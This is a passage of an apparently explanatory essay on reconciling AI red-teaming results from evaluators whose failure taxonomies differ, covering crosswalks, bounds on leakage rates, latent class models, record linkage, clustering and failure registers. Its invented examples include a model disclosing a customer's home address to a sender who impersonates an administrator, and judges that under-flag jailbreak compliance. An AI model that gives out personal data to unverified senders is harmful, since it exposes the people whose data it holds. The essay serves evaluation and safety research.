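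The repository sorts every risk in two ways. One taxonomy describes the cause: whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The other describes the domain, with seven areas of harm and their subdivisions. Someone classifying a risk can therefore record both how it arises and what it damages. B's "fraud" and C's "social engineering" are hard to match because each category records only one of these. The repository is also a useful checklist for risks that none of the evaluators looked for. It is less useful for estimating failure rates, because the number of frameworks that mention a risk doesn't measure how often a model fails.

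Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, merged lists that are closer to red-team findings. They listed every failure category named in 27 papers on the failures of AI agents and the tests used to find them, more than sixty in all. They grouped categories that seemed to overlap, and kept splitting and merging the groups until each concerned either a stage of an agent's work or the validity of the test itself. Six groups remained: errors in using tools, failures of planning, deterioration over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, safety and security failures, and faulty measurement.

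One of their examples shows how much judgment it takes to translate categories. They merged "hallucinated function names", from the ToolScan benchmark, with "incorrect function-call counts", from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, because they considered both to be failures to identify the right tool. But ToolScan also has categories for too few calls and for repeated calls, and a wrong number of calls seems to fit those better. All of these categories end up in the group for tool errors, so the choice doesn't affect the six groups, but it would affect counts at a finer level.

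Albayaydh and colleagues are somewhat reassured that several of the source papers had independently drawn similar distinctions, but they acknowledge that another team might put the boundaries elsewhere. They don't claim to have done a formal systematic review, and their description of the method doesn't include a second team repeating the grouping.

The number of categories is a compromise between ease of use and detail. Six groups are easy to apply but hide a great deal, as do the three in the EU example. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) criticises a taxonomy called AIR because classifying anything under its 314 types takes so much effort. If each of the three evaluators' combined 87 successes in the invented example went under a single type, at least 227 of the 314 would be empty.

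A merged list can at least prevent double counting if its builders map each outside category to only one merged category. The Mondo disease ontology, which Matentzoglu and colleagues describe, follows this rule for terms from other disease lists. If an outside category overlaps two merged categories, the builders have to assign it to one of them or sort its findings individually.

### Why counts don't follow the categories

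Suppose reviewers compare B's definitions with A's and conclude that B's "privacy" lies wholly inside A's "data leakage," while B's "fraud" only partly overlaps it, since some frauds work by extracting personal data and others don't. B had 18 privacy successes and 12 fraud successes in 200 attempts. All 18 privacy successes count as leakage by A's definition, and between 0 and 12 of the fraud successes do too. B's leakage rate is therefore between 18/200 and 30/200, or 9% to 15%.

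The same reasoning works for any target category, provided that each finding has exactly one label:

- lower bound = successes in categories wholly inside the target ÷ attempts
- upper bound = successes in categories that lie inside or may overlap the target ÷ attempts

Categories that reviewers have shown to be wholly outside the target don't count toward either bound. The gap between the bounds is the number of successes in doubtful categories divided by the number of attempts. For B, this is 12/200, or 6 percentage points.

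The range of 9% to 15% comes from not knowing which frauds were leaks, so it would stay the same if B made 2,000 attempts and got the same proportions. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. With 200 attempts, the 95% interval around 9% starts at about 6% and the one around 15% ends at about 21%, so a cautious range would be 6% to 21%. Both ranges also depend on B's judge. If some of the 170 attempts that B counted as failures would have been successes under A's rule, the true figure could be higher still. To narrow the 9% to 15% range, the evaluators need to read the fraud findings or have a sample of outputs labelled under both taxonomies.

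Even a wide range can be enough to compare two evaluators. A had 8 leakage successes in 400 attempts, or 2%, and B's lowest possible figure is 9%, so B recorded leakage more often than A however its fraud cases are classified, though its attacks, goals or judge may be the reason. Translating in the other direction is less informative. Because "data leakage" is broader than "privacy", anywhere from 0 to 8 of A's leakage successes could be privacy successes, and A's privacy rate is between 0% and 2% if its "harmful advice" contains none. If nobody can obtain C's definitions, "unsafe disclosure" and "social engineering" both remain doubtful, and C's leakage rate could be anything from 0% to 45% of its goals.

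SSSOM's relations don't fit these bounds perfectly, because the standard defines "exact" and "close" by whether two terms are interchangeable in searches, while counting depends on whether every finding in one category belongs in the other. Close and related matches should therefore both count as possible overlaps. A row marking two categories as not an exact match doesn't justify a zero, since they may still share findings. In the IBM records, AILuminate's "violent crimes" has only "related" links. These could help someone find a relevant test, but on those links alone, a hundred violent-crime findings would translate into between zero and a hundred cases of IBM's "toxic output".

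### Several labels, and "other"

Some evaluators allow a finding to have more than one label, so adding up the label counts can count it twice. Suppose B had 10 findings labelled "medical records" and 7 labelled "home addresses", both inside "data leakage". There are 17 leaks if each finding has one label, but between 10 and 17 if a finding can have both, because all seven address findings may also involve medical records. The lower bound is then the largest single count rather than the sum. A list of labels with one row per finding would give the exact total, and evaluators who can't publish the transcripts may still be able to publish that list.

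An "other" category contains whatever the rest of its list leaves out, so two evaluators' "other" categories don't necessarily match. If B had 6 further successes under "other", the leakage rate could be anywhere between 9% and 18% until someone read them. Linking a risk to such a category can also convey very little about the risk. IBM's records link an "other" category from MIT's causal taxonomy to plagiarism, toxic output and harm to the environment, among other risks, but this "other" means only that the source didn't clearly specify whether the harm was intentional.

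A large "other" category may be a sign that the target list needs more entries. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of AI agents at work, describes a way to add them. The researchers started with 8,356 model-written risk scenarios, 11 observed agent failures and 222 recorded incidents. A language model sorted the scenarios under the closest categories of an existing taxonomy, and people sorted the failures and incidents. The researchers set aside whatever had no suitable match, looked for recurring themes, and extended the taxonomy by hand to 15 main categories and 44 subcategories. Evaluators who do this should then recheck the findings they sorted earlier, because some may fit a new category better.

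### A missing count is not a zero

Evaluator A's report has no fraud category. A crosswalk can record this as "NoTermFound", but that value describes only A's list of categories, not whether A tried to elicit fraud. If 100 of evaluator B's 200 attempts aimed at fraud and the other 100 at privacy, the combined fraud rate for A and B depends on how many of A's attempts, if any, aimed at fraud.

| What A did | A's entry for fraud | Combined rate |
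|---|---|---|
| Never tried to elicit fraud | Not tested | 12/100 = 12% (B alone) |
| Tried 40 times without success | 0 of 40 | 12/140 = 8.6% |
| Tried 40 times and filed any successes under "harmful advice" | 0 to 4 of 40 | 12/140 to 16/140 = 8.6% to 11.4% |

Filling the gap with a zero and counting all 400 of A's attempts gives 12/500, or 2.4%, a fifth of the rate B measured. If A never tested for fraud, the whole reduction comes from attempts at something else. Even 40 fraud attempts without a success would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

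Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting the number of attempts in every category, including those with no successes, and by listing the categories they left out. The crosswalk then has to cover attempts as well as successes. Of B's 200 attempts, the 100 aimed at privacy count as leakage attempts under A's definition, and so do an unknown number of the 100 aimed at fraud. If all 88 failed fraud attempts were also leakage attempts but none of the 12 successful ones were, B's success rate on leakage attempts would be 18/188, or 9.6%. If all 12 successful fraud attempts were leakage attempts but none of the failed ones were, the rate would be 30/112, or 26.8%.

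## Inferring shared failure categories from the findings

With only a crosswalk, B's leakage rate could be anywhere between 9% and 15% until someone reads B's 12 fraud findings. But a larger evaluator may have thousands of findings, or may be unable to release its transcripts. A statistician can instead treat the true failure mode behind each finding as unknown, and each evaluator's label as imperfect evidence about it. If some outputs have labels from more than one evaluator, the statistician can estimate the failure modes and the evaluators' labelling habits together.

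The main advantage of inferring shared categories from the findings is that nobody has to declare one evaluator's list correct. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) fits datasets with at least ten non-equivalent harm schemes into six categories by hand, and calls this mapping "a documented judgment, not a measurement". A statistical model replaces part of that judgment with an estimate that has a margin of error. It also gives the probability that each finding belongs to each category, so reviewers can focus on the findings whose category is uncertain.

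The approach depends on evaluators' labels differing systematically, and there is good evidence that judges' labels do. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight model judges the same answers to jailbreak prompts and the same four-class rubric. One judge never used the compliance class in 900 answers, although it agreed with the reference judge on 78% of them. It and two others tended to label compliant answers as evasion. An analyst who knows about such a bias can correct for it, whereas a majority vote gives the judge's mistakes the same weight as any other label. *RADAR* (2025) describes another systematic difference, in which a judge from the same model family as the system under test is less likely to call an attack successful.

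There seems to be no published latent class analysis of several red teams' findings. In the closest work, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits a latent class model to yes-or-no verdicts from model judges, and *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates the error patterns of human and model raters together without an answer key. Both deal with raters who choose from the same set of verdicts, which is an easier problem than reconciling different taxonomies. The rest of the method comes from crowdsourcing, satellite imaging, medicine and census work, and it is still unknown how well it would work for red teaming.

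### Forty outputs with two sets of labels

Suppose that A and B both label the same 40 successful attacks, each under its own list.

| | B: "privacy" | B: "fraud" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "data leakage" | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| A: "harmful advice" | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 19 | 21 | 40 |

A counts 5 of the 21 outputs that B calls fraud as leakage. If the same share holds for the 12 fraud successes from B's own testing, about 2.9 of them were leaks. With the 18 privacy successes, B's leakage rate is

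(18 + 12 × 5/21) / 200 = 10.4%

This estimate assumes that B's 12 frauds involve leaks as often as the 21 in the shared outputs do. That assumption would be wrong if the shared outputs were mostly fake invoices while B's own red teamers mostly tried to extract account details. The sample is also small enough that 5 out of 21 is compatible with a true share of about 11% to 45%, which would put B's rate between 9.6% and 11.7%. That range doesn't allow for chance in B's 200 attempts, but it is still much narrower than the range from the crosswalk.

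The calculation also treats A's labels as correct. If A mistook some of the five disputed outputs for leaks, the true rate is closer to 9%. To allow for mistakes by both evaluators, the statistician needs a model of how evaluators assign labels.

### The latent class model

A latent class is an unobserved category that a statistician infers from observed labels. *Categorising the World into Local Climate Zones* (Hechinger, Zhu and Kauermann, 2023) traces such models to work by Lazarsfeld in 1950. Here, each finding belongs to one of r latent classes, which stand for the true failure modes. Class k accounts for a share π(k) of the findings, and the shares add up to 1. For a finding in class k, evaluator A chooses label a with probability A(a|k), and evaluator B chooses label b with probability B(b|k).

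The model also assumes that the two labels are independent once the class is fixed. If a finding is a leak, knowing which label A gave it doesn't help to predict B's. The probability that a finding belongs to class k and gets labels a and b is therefore the product π(k) × A(a|k) × B(b|k). Since nobody sees the class, the probability of the two labels is the sum of this product over all classes:

P(a, b) = Σ π(k) × A(a|k) × B(b|k)

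Suppose 60% of findings are leaks and 40% are harmful advice. A labels 90% of each class correctly, and B calls 20% of the leaks and 95% of the advice "fraud". The probability that A chooses "data leakage" and B chooses "fraud" is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 for leaks plus 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.95 for advice, or 14.6%. Under this model, the expected number of such outputs among the 40 is 5.8, close to the 5 in the table.

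Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because some findings confuse everyone and evaluators may use similar judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that the assumption is a poor fit for model judges because shared training data, architectures and prompt templates lead them to make some of the same mistakes. If two judges mislabel the same kind of answer, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are.

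### A confusion matrix for each evaluator

Dawid and Skene's 1979 version of the model describes each evaluator's labelling habits with a confusion matrix. Each row is a true class, each column is a label, and each entry is the probability that the evaluator gives that label to a finding of that class. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) presents the model as assuming that each annotator's behaviour is constant and that a label depends on an item only through the item's true class. An evaluator who becomes stricter halfway through, or who labels long conversations less carefully than short ones, doesn't fit these assumptions.

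Crowdsourcing projects usually give everyone the same list of labels, so the matrix is square and the correct labels lie on its diagonal. But the mathematics doesn't require this. Simpson, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, allow the number of labels to differ from the number of true classes, and the general model in Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, allows each observer a list of a different length. The matrix is then rectangular. Here are invented matrices for A and B, with three true failure modes and two labels each:

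| True failure mode | A: "data leakage" | A: "harmful advice" | B: "privacy" | B: "fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak with no scam | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Scam that extracts personal data | 80% | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Scam that involves no personal data | 5% | 95% | 2% | 98% |

Together with the class shares, these matrices form an estimated crosswalk. Suppose the three failure modes account for 50%, 10% and 40% of findings. B then labels 50.7% of all findings "fraud", and 11.5% of all findings get both that label from B and "data leakage" from A. So A would label about 23% of B's fraud findings "data leakage", and B would label 20% of A's data leakage findings "fraud". The model estimates the overlap in each direction, while a hand-made crosswalk would record the two categories as "related".

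These numbers depend on the class shares. If scams that extract personal data became more common, A would label more of B's fraud findings as leakage, even if neither evaluator changed its labelling.

### Fitting the model

The statistician could fill in the confusion matrices by counting if the true class of every finding were known, and could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each class for every finding if the matrices and class shares were known. Neither the true classes nor the matrices and shares are known at the start, so the usual method, expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates between the two calculations.

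1. Start with a guess at the class shares and the confusion matrices.
2. Use them to calculate the probability of each class for every finding.
3. Treat those probabilities as fractional counts, and work out new class shares and matrices from them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Under the earlier guesses for two classes, leaks and advice, an output that A calls leakage and B calls fraud has a weight of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.108 as a leak and 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.038 as advice. The probability that it is a leak is 0.108/0.146, or 74%, so each of the five disputed outputs counts as 0.74 of a leak and 0.26 of an advice case. Repeating this step for all 40 outputs gives an estimated total of 23.2 leaks, or 58%. The estimate of how often A labels a leak correctly rises from 90% to 98%, and the next round starts from these new figures.

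Hechinger and colleagues use a variant that randomly draws a class for each item in every round, in proportion to the probabilities. In their data, 11 experts voted on which of 17 landscape types each of 159,581 satellite images showed. The random draws made the computation manageable and provided a measure of uncertainty for the confusion matrix.

Simpson and colleagues' Bayesian version adds prior beliefs in the form of imaginary earlier findings. For example, a statistician might start as if A had already labelled ten known leaks, nine of them correctly. If A then labels only two real leaks, those two can't push its estimated accuracy to 0% or 100%. The method also handles findings that only some evaluators labelled. Simpson and colleagues tested it on a citizen science project where volunteers looked for supernovae, and report that it far outperformed other established ways of combining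 the volunteers' decisions.

### Different mixes of failures at each site

So far the model has a single set of class shares. If a statistician applied it to the STAR and DEF CON exercises together, some of the difference in how much each exercise covered bias could appear in the confusion matrices as a difference in labelling.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted learning via probabilistic subpopulation matching*, deal with the same problem among hospitals. They want to predict long COVID in children at one hospital with the help of data from others, whose patients differ. Their model assumes that every hospital has the same subgroups of patients in different proportions. In their notation, λ(s, k) is the share of subgroup k at site s, and the distribution of the patient variables z at that site is

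P(z at site s) = Σ λ(s, k) × f(z|k)

The function f, which describes what patients in subgroup k look like, does not depend on the site. Each site therefore helps define the subgroups, even if its mix of patients is unusual. For red teaming, z would contain details that every evaluator records the same way, such as the attack technique or the type of information disclosed. Labels from different taxonomies can enter the model through each evaluator's confusion matrix.

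Separating B's mix of findings from its labelling habits changes its estimated leak rate. If A's labels are correct, the shared set contains 24 leaks. B labelled 19 of them (79%) "privacy" and never used that label for harmful advice. Suppose B labels its own findings the same way but has a different mix of them. Its 18 privacy successes are then 79% of its leaks, so it had 18 ÷ (19/24), or about 22.7, leaks in 200 attempts. That is a rate of 11.4% instead of 10.4%.

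The lower figure assumes that B's frauds involve leaks as often in its own testing as in the shared set. The higher one assumes that B calls the same proportion of leaks "privacy" in both. These assumptions can't both hold here, because "privacy" makes up 60% of B's own successes but only 47.5% of the shared set. If the evaluators drew the 21 shared frauds at random from B's records, 10.4% is the better estimate. If the shared outputs came from elsewhere and have a different mix, the higher figure's assumption of a stable confusion matrix is more natural. It could still fail, because B would call a smaller share of leaks "privacy" at a site where more of them were data-stealing scams.

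Liu and colleagues' method requires the same variables at every site and a known number of classes. Red teams rarely meet either condition. The classes would also have to mean the same thing at every site, which is doubtful if one evaluator tests a chatbot and another tests the same model with access to email.

### What the labels cannot settle

Without shared outputs, the totals fit any pairing of categories. If leakage corresponds to privacy, it makes up 67% of A's successes (8 of 12) and 60% of B's (18 of 30). If leakage corresponds to fraud, it makes up 67% of A's and 40% of B's. Both pairings fit all four totals exactly, since each site can have its own mix of failures. The first pairing's closer percentages don't show that it is correct, because two unrelated categories can easily be of similar size.

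Even a well-fitted model doesn't name its classes. Swapping the numbers of classes 1 and 2 throughout doesn't change the predicted labels, a problem called label switching. With six classes, there are 720 equivalent numberings. If all evaluators used the same list of categories, the statistician can usually name each class after its most common label. *Blind Multiclass Ensemble Classification* (2017) settles the order by assuming that most annotators are better than random, so that the largest entries lie on the diagonal. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* uses the majority vote to settle it. Evaluators with different taxonomies have no common diagonal and may have no majority label. Someone then has to read the most typical findings in each class and decide what they have in common, which brings back some of the judgment the model was supposed to replace.

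A more serious problem arises with only two evaluators. For two classes and two labels each, the model has five unknowns, namely one class share and two probabilities for each evaluator. The table of 40 outputs contains only three independent numbers. Two very different accounts fit it perfectly:

- A is always right. There are 24 leaks, and B mislabels 5 of them as fraud.
- B is always right, and its privacy cases are the only true leaks. There are 19 leaks, and A mislabels 5 frauds as leakage.

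The model can also divide the five disputed outputs between these accounts in any proportion and still fit exactly. B's leakage rate would be 9% under the second account and 10.4% or 11.4% under the first. EM doesn't help, because a run that starts from either account stays there. More data of the same kind wouldn't help either, since 40,000 outputs in the same proportions would leave the same choice. Allman and colleagues report the general result, due to the mathematician Joseph Kruskal, that tables from two observers have no unique explanation when there are two or more classes.

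Extra assumptions can resolve this. The 10.4% estimate assumes that A makes no mistakes. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), which works from pairs of annotators, includes simulations with one perfect annotator and others with one who, for every true class, is more likely to choose the correct label than any other. Evaluators could also have experts determine the true class of some outputs.

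### Three evaluators and Kruskal's condition

A third evaluator makes it possible to do without such assumptions. Kruskal's theorem, as Allman and colleagues apply it to latent classes, gives each confusion matrix a rank R. This is the largest number such that any R rows of the matrix are linearly independent, meaning that no row among them is a weighted sum of the others. The rank measures how well the evaluator's labels separate the classes. The class shares and all three matrices have a unique solution, apart from the numbering of the classes, if every class has some findings and

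R(A) + R(B) + R(C) ≥ 2r + 2

For almost all matrices, the rank is the number of classes or the number of labels, whichever is smaller, so the condition is easy to check in advance. Three evaluators with two labels each can identify two classes, because 2 + 2 + 2 equals the required 6. Three classes require 8, so adding an evaluator with two labels wouldn't be enough to recover the three failure modes in the invented matrices above. For six classes, lists of six, six and two labels are enough, because 6 + 6 + 2 equals the required 14. The third evaluator can therefore have a much coarser taxonomy than the others.

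Yes-or-no labels are less informative. Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 of them are enough for r classes, where the brackets mean rounding up, so seven are enough for six classes. Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of observed quantities isn't a safe test of whether the solution is unique. Allman and colleagues cite an example from the statistician Leo Goodman with three classes and four yes-or-no labels, where infinitely many solutions fit even though the model has 14 unknowns and the table has 15 independent numbers.

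Some confusion matrices are exceptions to the simple count, and Bin Safi's results suggest that these exceptions may matter in practice. If a judge labels compliant and evasive answers identically, two rows of its matrix are the same and the matrix's rank is 1. With four classes and two good judges, the sum is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, one short of the required 10. The third judge doesn't help separate compliance from evasion, so those two classes are as ambiguous as they would be with only two judges. A judge that almost never distinguishes them still satisfies the condition, but the estimates would need a great deal of data. Bin Safi recommends counting how often each judge uses each class, which costs nothing and needs no human labels.

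Suitable data for model judges may not be hard to collect. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) had three judges score about 280,000 answers. All three agreed on about 22% of the answers, and pairs of judges agreed on roughly 36% to 53%. The study combined the scores by majority vote, but anyone with the individual scores could fit a confusion matrix for each judge, though the doubts about independence would still apply.

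### How many shared outputs it takes

The theorem describes what could be learned from unlimited data, but red teams might share only a few dozen outputs. With ten classes and three evaluators who each have ten labels, the model has 9 free class shares and 270 free label probabilities. Forty outputs are too few to estimate all 279. Most cells of the matrices would be empty, and the result would depend mainly on the starting guess or the prior.

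Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, measured how quickly the Dawid–Skene model weakens on small samples. Ahn combined five model judges' ratings of summaries, dialogue replies and translations, then compared the results with human ratings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order.

| Material | All items: plain mean / Dawid–Skene | 50 items: plain mean / Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.521 / 0.555 | 0.526 / 0.529 |
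| Dialogue replies | 0.672 / 0.695 | 0.668 / 0.678 |
| Translations | 0.416 / 0.423 | 0.402 / 0.399 |

With 50 items, the model lost most of its advantage on summaries and fell slightly below the plain mean on translations. In a further test with 30 random groups of five judges, it fell below the mean on all three materials at 50 items. Ahn's alternative places each item on a single quality scale and needs far fewer numbers per judge. That works for ratings from bad to good, but failure categories such as fraud and privacy have no natural order, so the method wouldn't transfer directly.

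These results strongly support collecting some expert labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) examines how best to use a small number of them and treats calibrating all the judges as a main option. In red-teaming, a few dozen outputs with a known class would show what each class represents and remove much of the ambiguity between two evaluators. If the evaluators can share every transcript, they may not need a latent class model. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merged the categories of nine safety datasets into 15 and relabelled the whole corpus, because mapping the old labels directly would have introduced mismatches and noise. Several models proposed the new labels, and people settled the disputes. A latent class model is more useful when evaluators can show each other a modest shared set but must keep the rest of their findings private.

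### Record linkage

Even without doubly labelled outputs, a statistician can still ask whether a finding from A and a finding from B describe the same failure mode. Census offices face a similar question when they look for the same person in two files that share no identification number. Fellegi and Sunter published the standard method in 1969, and Larsen (2012), in *An Experiment with Hierarchical Bayesian Record Linkage*, presents it as a latent class model with two classes of record pairs, matches and non-matches. The data for each pair are yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the surnames agree, and the model assumes the answers are independent within each class.

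Red-team reports can supply such fields. In the system that *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes, each finding has a severity, a score, the prompt and response, the attack strategy, and tags from published taxonomies such as OWASP's. A's 10 distinct failures and B's 15 make 150 pairs. If 5 are true matches, the odds that a random pair matches are 5 to 145. Suppose three fields agree with these invented probabilities:

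| Field | Agrees among matches | Agrees among non-matches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack goal | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| Attack technique | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| Severity | 60% | 30% | 2 |

If a pair agrees on all three, the odds rise by a factor of 4.5 × 8 × 2 = 72, to about 2.5 to 1, so the probability of a match is 71%. If the severities differ, the probability drops to 41%. Larsen mentions 0.90 as a possible cut-off for declaring a match, with less certain pairs going to human reviewers. Under that rule, reviewers would read even the pairs that agree on all three.

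EM can estimate these probabilities, which are not known in advance, from the 150 pairs. Three yes-or-no fields are just enough under Kruskal's condition, because the fields take the place of the three evaluators. Larsen also suggests two helpful constraints. A field should agree more often among matches than among non-matches, and if each finding has at most one partner, no more than 10 of the 150 pairs (6.7%) can match.

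The method works less well for failures than for people. Two records either concern the same person or don't, but two findings may share a cause at one level of detail and not at another. One of A's failures may also match three of B's if B removed fewer repeats. The fields aren't independent either, because certain goals tend to go with certain techniques. Finally, the two classes that fit best could separate pairs of findings about privacy from all other pairs, rather than matches from non-matches.

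Census offices also save work by comparing only records that share some feature, such as a district. If red teams compared only findings in categories with similar names, a fraud that A had filed under "harmful advice" would never be compared with the same fraud in B's report. In *Regression Modeling and File Matching Using Possibly Erroneous Matching Variables*, Dalzell and Reiter (2017) address this by treating the true value of an unreliable field as unknown, so a record can move into a different group of possible partners while the model is being fitted. They find that records with known links or known true values, which they call "seeds", are crucial for reliable estimates. Their default model assumes that wrong values occur at random. Differences between taxonomies are systematic, so red teams would have to change the model, which Dalzell and Reiter say is possible.

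### Clustering the texts of findings

Clustering ignores the evaluators' labels and groups findings by the content of their text. Software typically converts each text into an embedding and looks for dense groups, as Weidinger and colleagues did to produce their twenty clusters. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) clustered the prompts of several safety benchmarks together and found six types of harm, with some benchmarks concentrated on particular types. Clustering can therefore place all evaluators' findings in one set of categories even if the evaluators never labelled the same output.

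Groups of similar findings can reveal problems that individual verdicts miss. *Taxi* (2026) reports a cluster of nearly identical authentication failures among many unrelated runs of AI agents. Each failure would have looked minor alone, but they all came from a single revoked access token.

Texts on the same subject may describe different failure modes. Clustering the texts directly would probably group two conversations about bank accounts even if one is a privacy leak and the other is advice on fraud. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) therefore clusters explanations of failures instead of the raw records, which come from robots and driving videos. A model that can interpret images first explains why each failure happened. A language model then groups the explanations several times, with a differently worded instruction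 each time, and merges the results into one taxonomy. It then assigns each failure to a category and sets aside any that don't fit.

Gupta and colleagues use several wordings because the wording affects the clusters. The clusters also depend on the explanations. Another model compared these explanations with experts' and accepted 76% of them for simulated kitchen robots and 57% for real robots. A mistaken explanation can put a failure in the wrong category before any clustering begins. The same would apply to red-team findings, and if evaluators write their own explanations, the clusters may partly reflect who wrote each explanation.

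The number of clusters depends on settings and on the amount of data. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) found 14 clusters of successful queries in one configuration of its attack system and 24 in another that had more successes, although the two had comparable coverage of harm categories. The software required at least 15 members per cluster. Under that rule, A's 12 successes couldn't form their own cluster, however distinctive they were.

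### Leaving the number of classes open

All the models above except clustering require the number of classes to be fixed in advance. A Dirichlet process allows new classes to appear as findings accumulate. It can be pictured as breaking up a stick of length 1. The first class gets a random piece, the next gets a random part of the remainder, and so on, so some length is always left for classes that nobody has seen. Dalzell and Reiter use a version with a generous maximum number of classes, such as 30, which they raise if every class is used.

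The parameter α controls how readily new classes appear. After n findings, the probability that the next one belongs to a new class is α/(α + n), before anyone looks at its contents. For the 42 successes of A and B combined, the expected number of classes is about 4 if α is 1 and about 12 if α is 5. The contents of the findings then raise or lower the estimate, but with so few findings, the choice of α would still affect it considerably. Dalzell and Reiter estimate α from the data instead of fixing it, which makes the choice less arbitrary but adds no information to the 42 findings.

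A hierarchical Dirichlet process extends the idea to several sites. As in the model of Liu and colleagues, all the sites draw their classes from one common pool and each has its own shares, but the number of classes is not fixed. A failure mode that only C discovered can join the pool and have a share close to zero at A and B. But the process tends to add small surplus classes, so a class with two findings may be a rare failure mode or an artifact of the model. The sites also still need comparable data. If each evaluator supplies only labels from its own taxonomy, leaving the number of classes open makes it even harder to determine how the taxonomies correspond.

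A hierarchical beta process gives each finding a set of features instead of a single class, so a scam email can have both "fraud" and "social engineering". The more often a feature has appeared, the more likely it is to appear in a new finding, and new features can appear at any time. The sites share the same features, but the frequency of each feature varies by site. This flexibility makes the features harder to identify. If fraud and social engineering nearly always occur together, the data can't show whether they are two features or one.

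People can also add categories to a list as they go, without a statistical model. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), annotators listed initial failure modes from a small sample, and a language model sorted the remaining failures into those modes or "other". The annotators then added any new modes they found and repeated the process until no more appeared. The procedure is easy to follow, but it can miss a new failure mode if the language model assigns it to an existing category.

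None of these methods ensures that a class corresponds to something a developer can fix. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest a more practical definition, under which a failure counts as new if the existing mitigations for earlier failures wouldn't address it. If a filter that stops the model from disclosing account details would block both a leak that A found and a scam that B found, the two would count as the same failure mode, even if their labels and transcripts were very different. Applying this rule requires knowing what each mitigation would block, which evaluators outside the company may be unable to find out.

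## Listing distinct failures instead of pooling rates

A developer who mainly wants to repair a model may not need shared categories or comparable success rates. The developer can collect each evaluator's failures, check that they are real, merge duplicates and list the distinct failures in a single register. The developer can then keep each evaluator's success rates separate and record them with the attacks, judge and number of attempts used to measure them.

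Listing distinct failures works because a reproduced failure proves that the failure is possible, whatever methods the evaluator used. Suppose B's red teamers persuade the model to give out a home address, and the developer's staff get the same result with the same messages. B may have a lenient judge and easier goals than A, which is reason to distrust the comparison between 15% and 3%, but the model still gave out the address. Kaur calculates that if a checking procedure wrongly confirms a failure with probability ε, a confirmed failure is 1/ε times as probable for a model that can fail in this way as for one that can't. A procedure that wrongly confirms failures 1% of the time gives a ratio of 100. A clean result gives a ratio close to 1, because a model that fails very rarely would usually pass the test too.

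A register is also more stable than a pooled rate when new evidence arrives. In the invented example, 3,600 further attempts by A would cut the pooled rate from 12.4% to 4.5%, but they wouldn't remove any of B's 15 distinct failures. The register keeps the exact prompts that testers need to check a fix.

A list of distinct failures doesn't show how common each one is. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts takes up one row, and so does one that occurs in half of attempts. The length of the list also depends on how long evaluators looked. *HoF-Bench* (2026) had AI models search for 95 known security flaws and found that a single pass recovered, on average, 68% of the flaws that the same model found over four identical passes. A team that stopped after one pass would list fewer flaws and make the same system look safer. The list therefore has to record how often each failure recurs and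 how much work went into finding it.

### What an entry holds

This invented entry combines one finding from A and one from B.

| Field | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Model gave a customer's home address to a sender who claimed to be an administrator | Same, but the sender claimed to be a delivery driver |
| System | Model version, system prompt, filters on | Same version, filters off |
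| Steps | One message, full text attached | Three messages, full text attached |
| Reruns that failed again | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Evaluator's own category | "Data leakage" | "Privacy" |
| Severity | High | Medium |
| Search effort | 400 attempts, 60 hours | 200 attempts, 35 hours |
| Match | Same failure: neither sender proved who they were | |

The rerun counts matter because many failures recur only some of the time. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) reports 248 unique findings from AI agents that searched for flaws in Windows. For 186 of them, the attached program crashed the system in all four replays, so a quarter did not reproduce every time. Failures in language models can be at least as intermittent. A failure that occurs in 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten reruns, so ten clean reruns don't justify deleting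 it from the list.

Current reporting forms often leave out the settings. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they needed the model's version, the access channel (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the location, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

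FLARE-AI is an open-source form with 6 required fields and up to 30 in total. Someone who finds a flaw can send one machine-readable report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. Majumdar and colleagues proposed something similar in 2025, with coordination centres that would route reports by tag, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3". Either system would make it easier to collect findings in one format. But FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, so somebody else would have to maintain the register and merge duplicates. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

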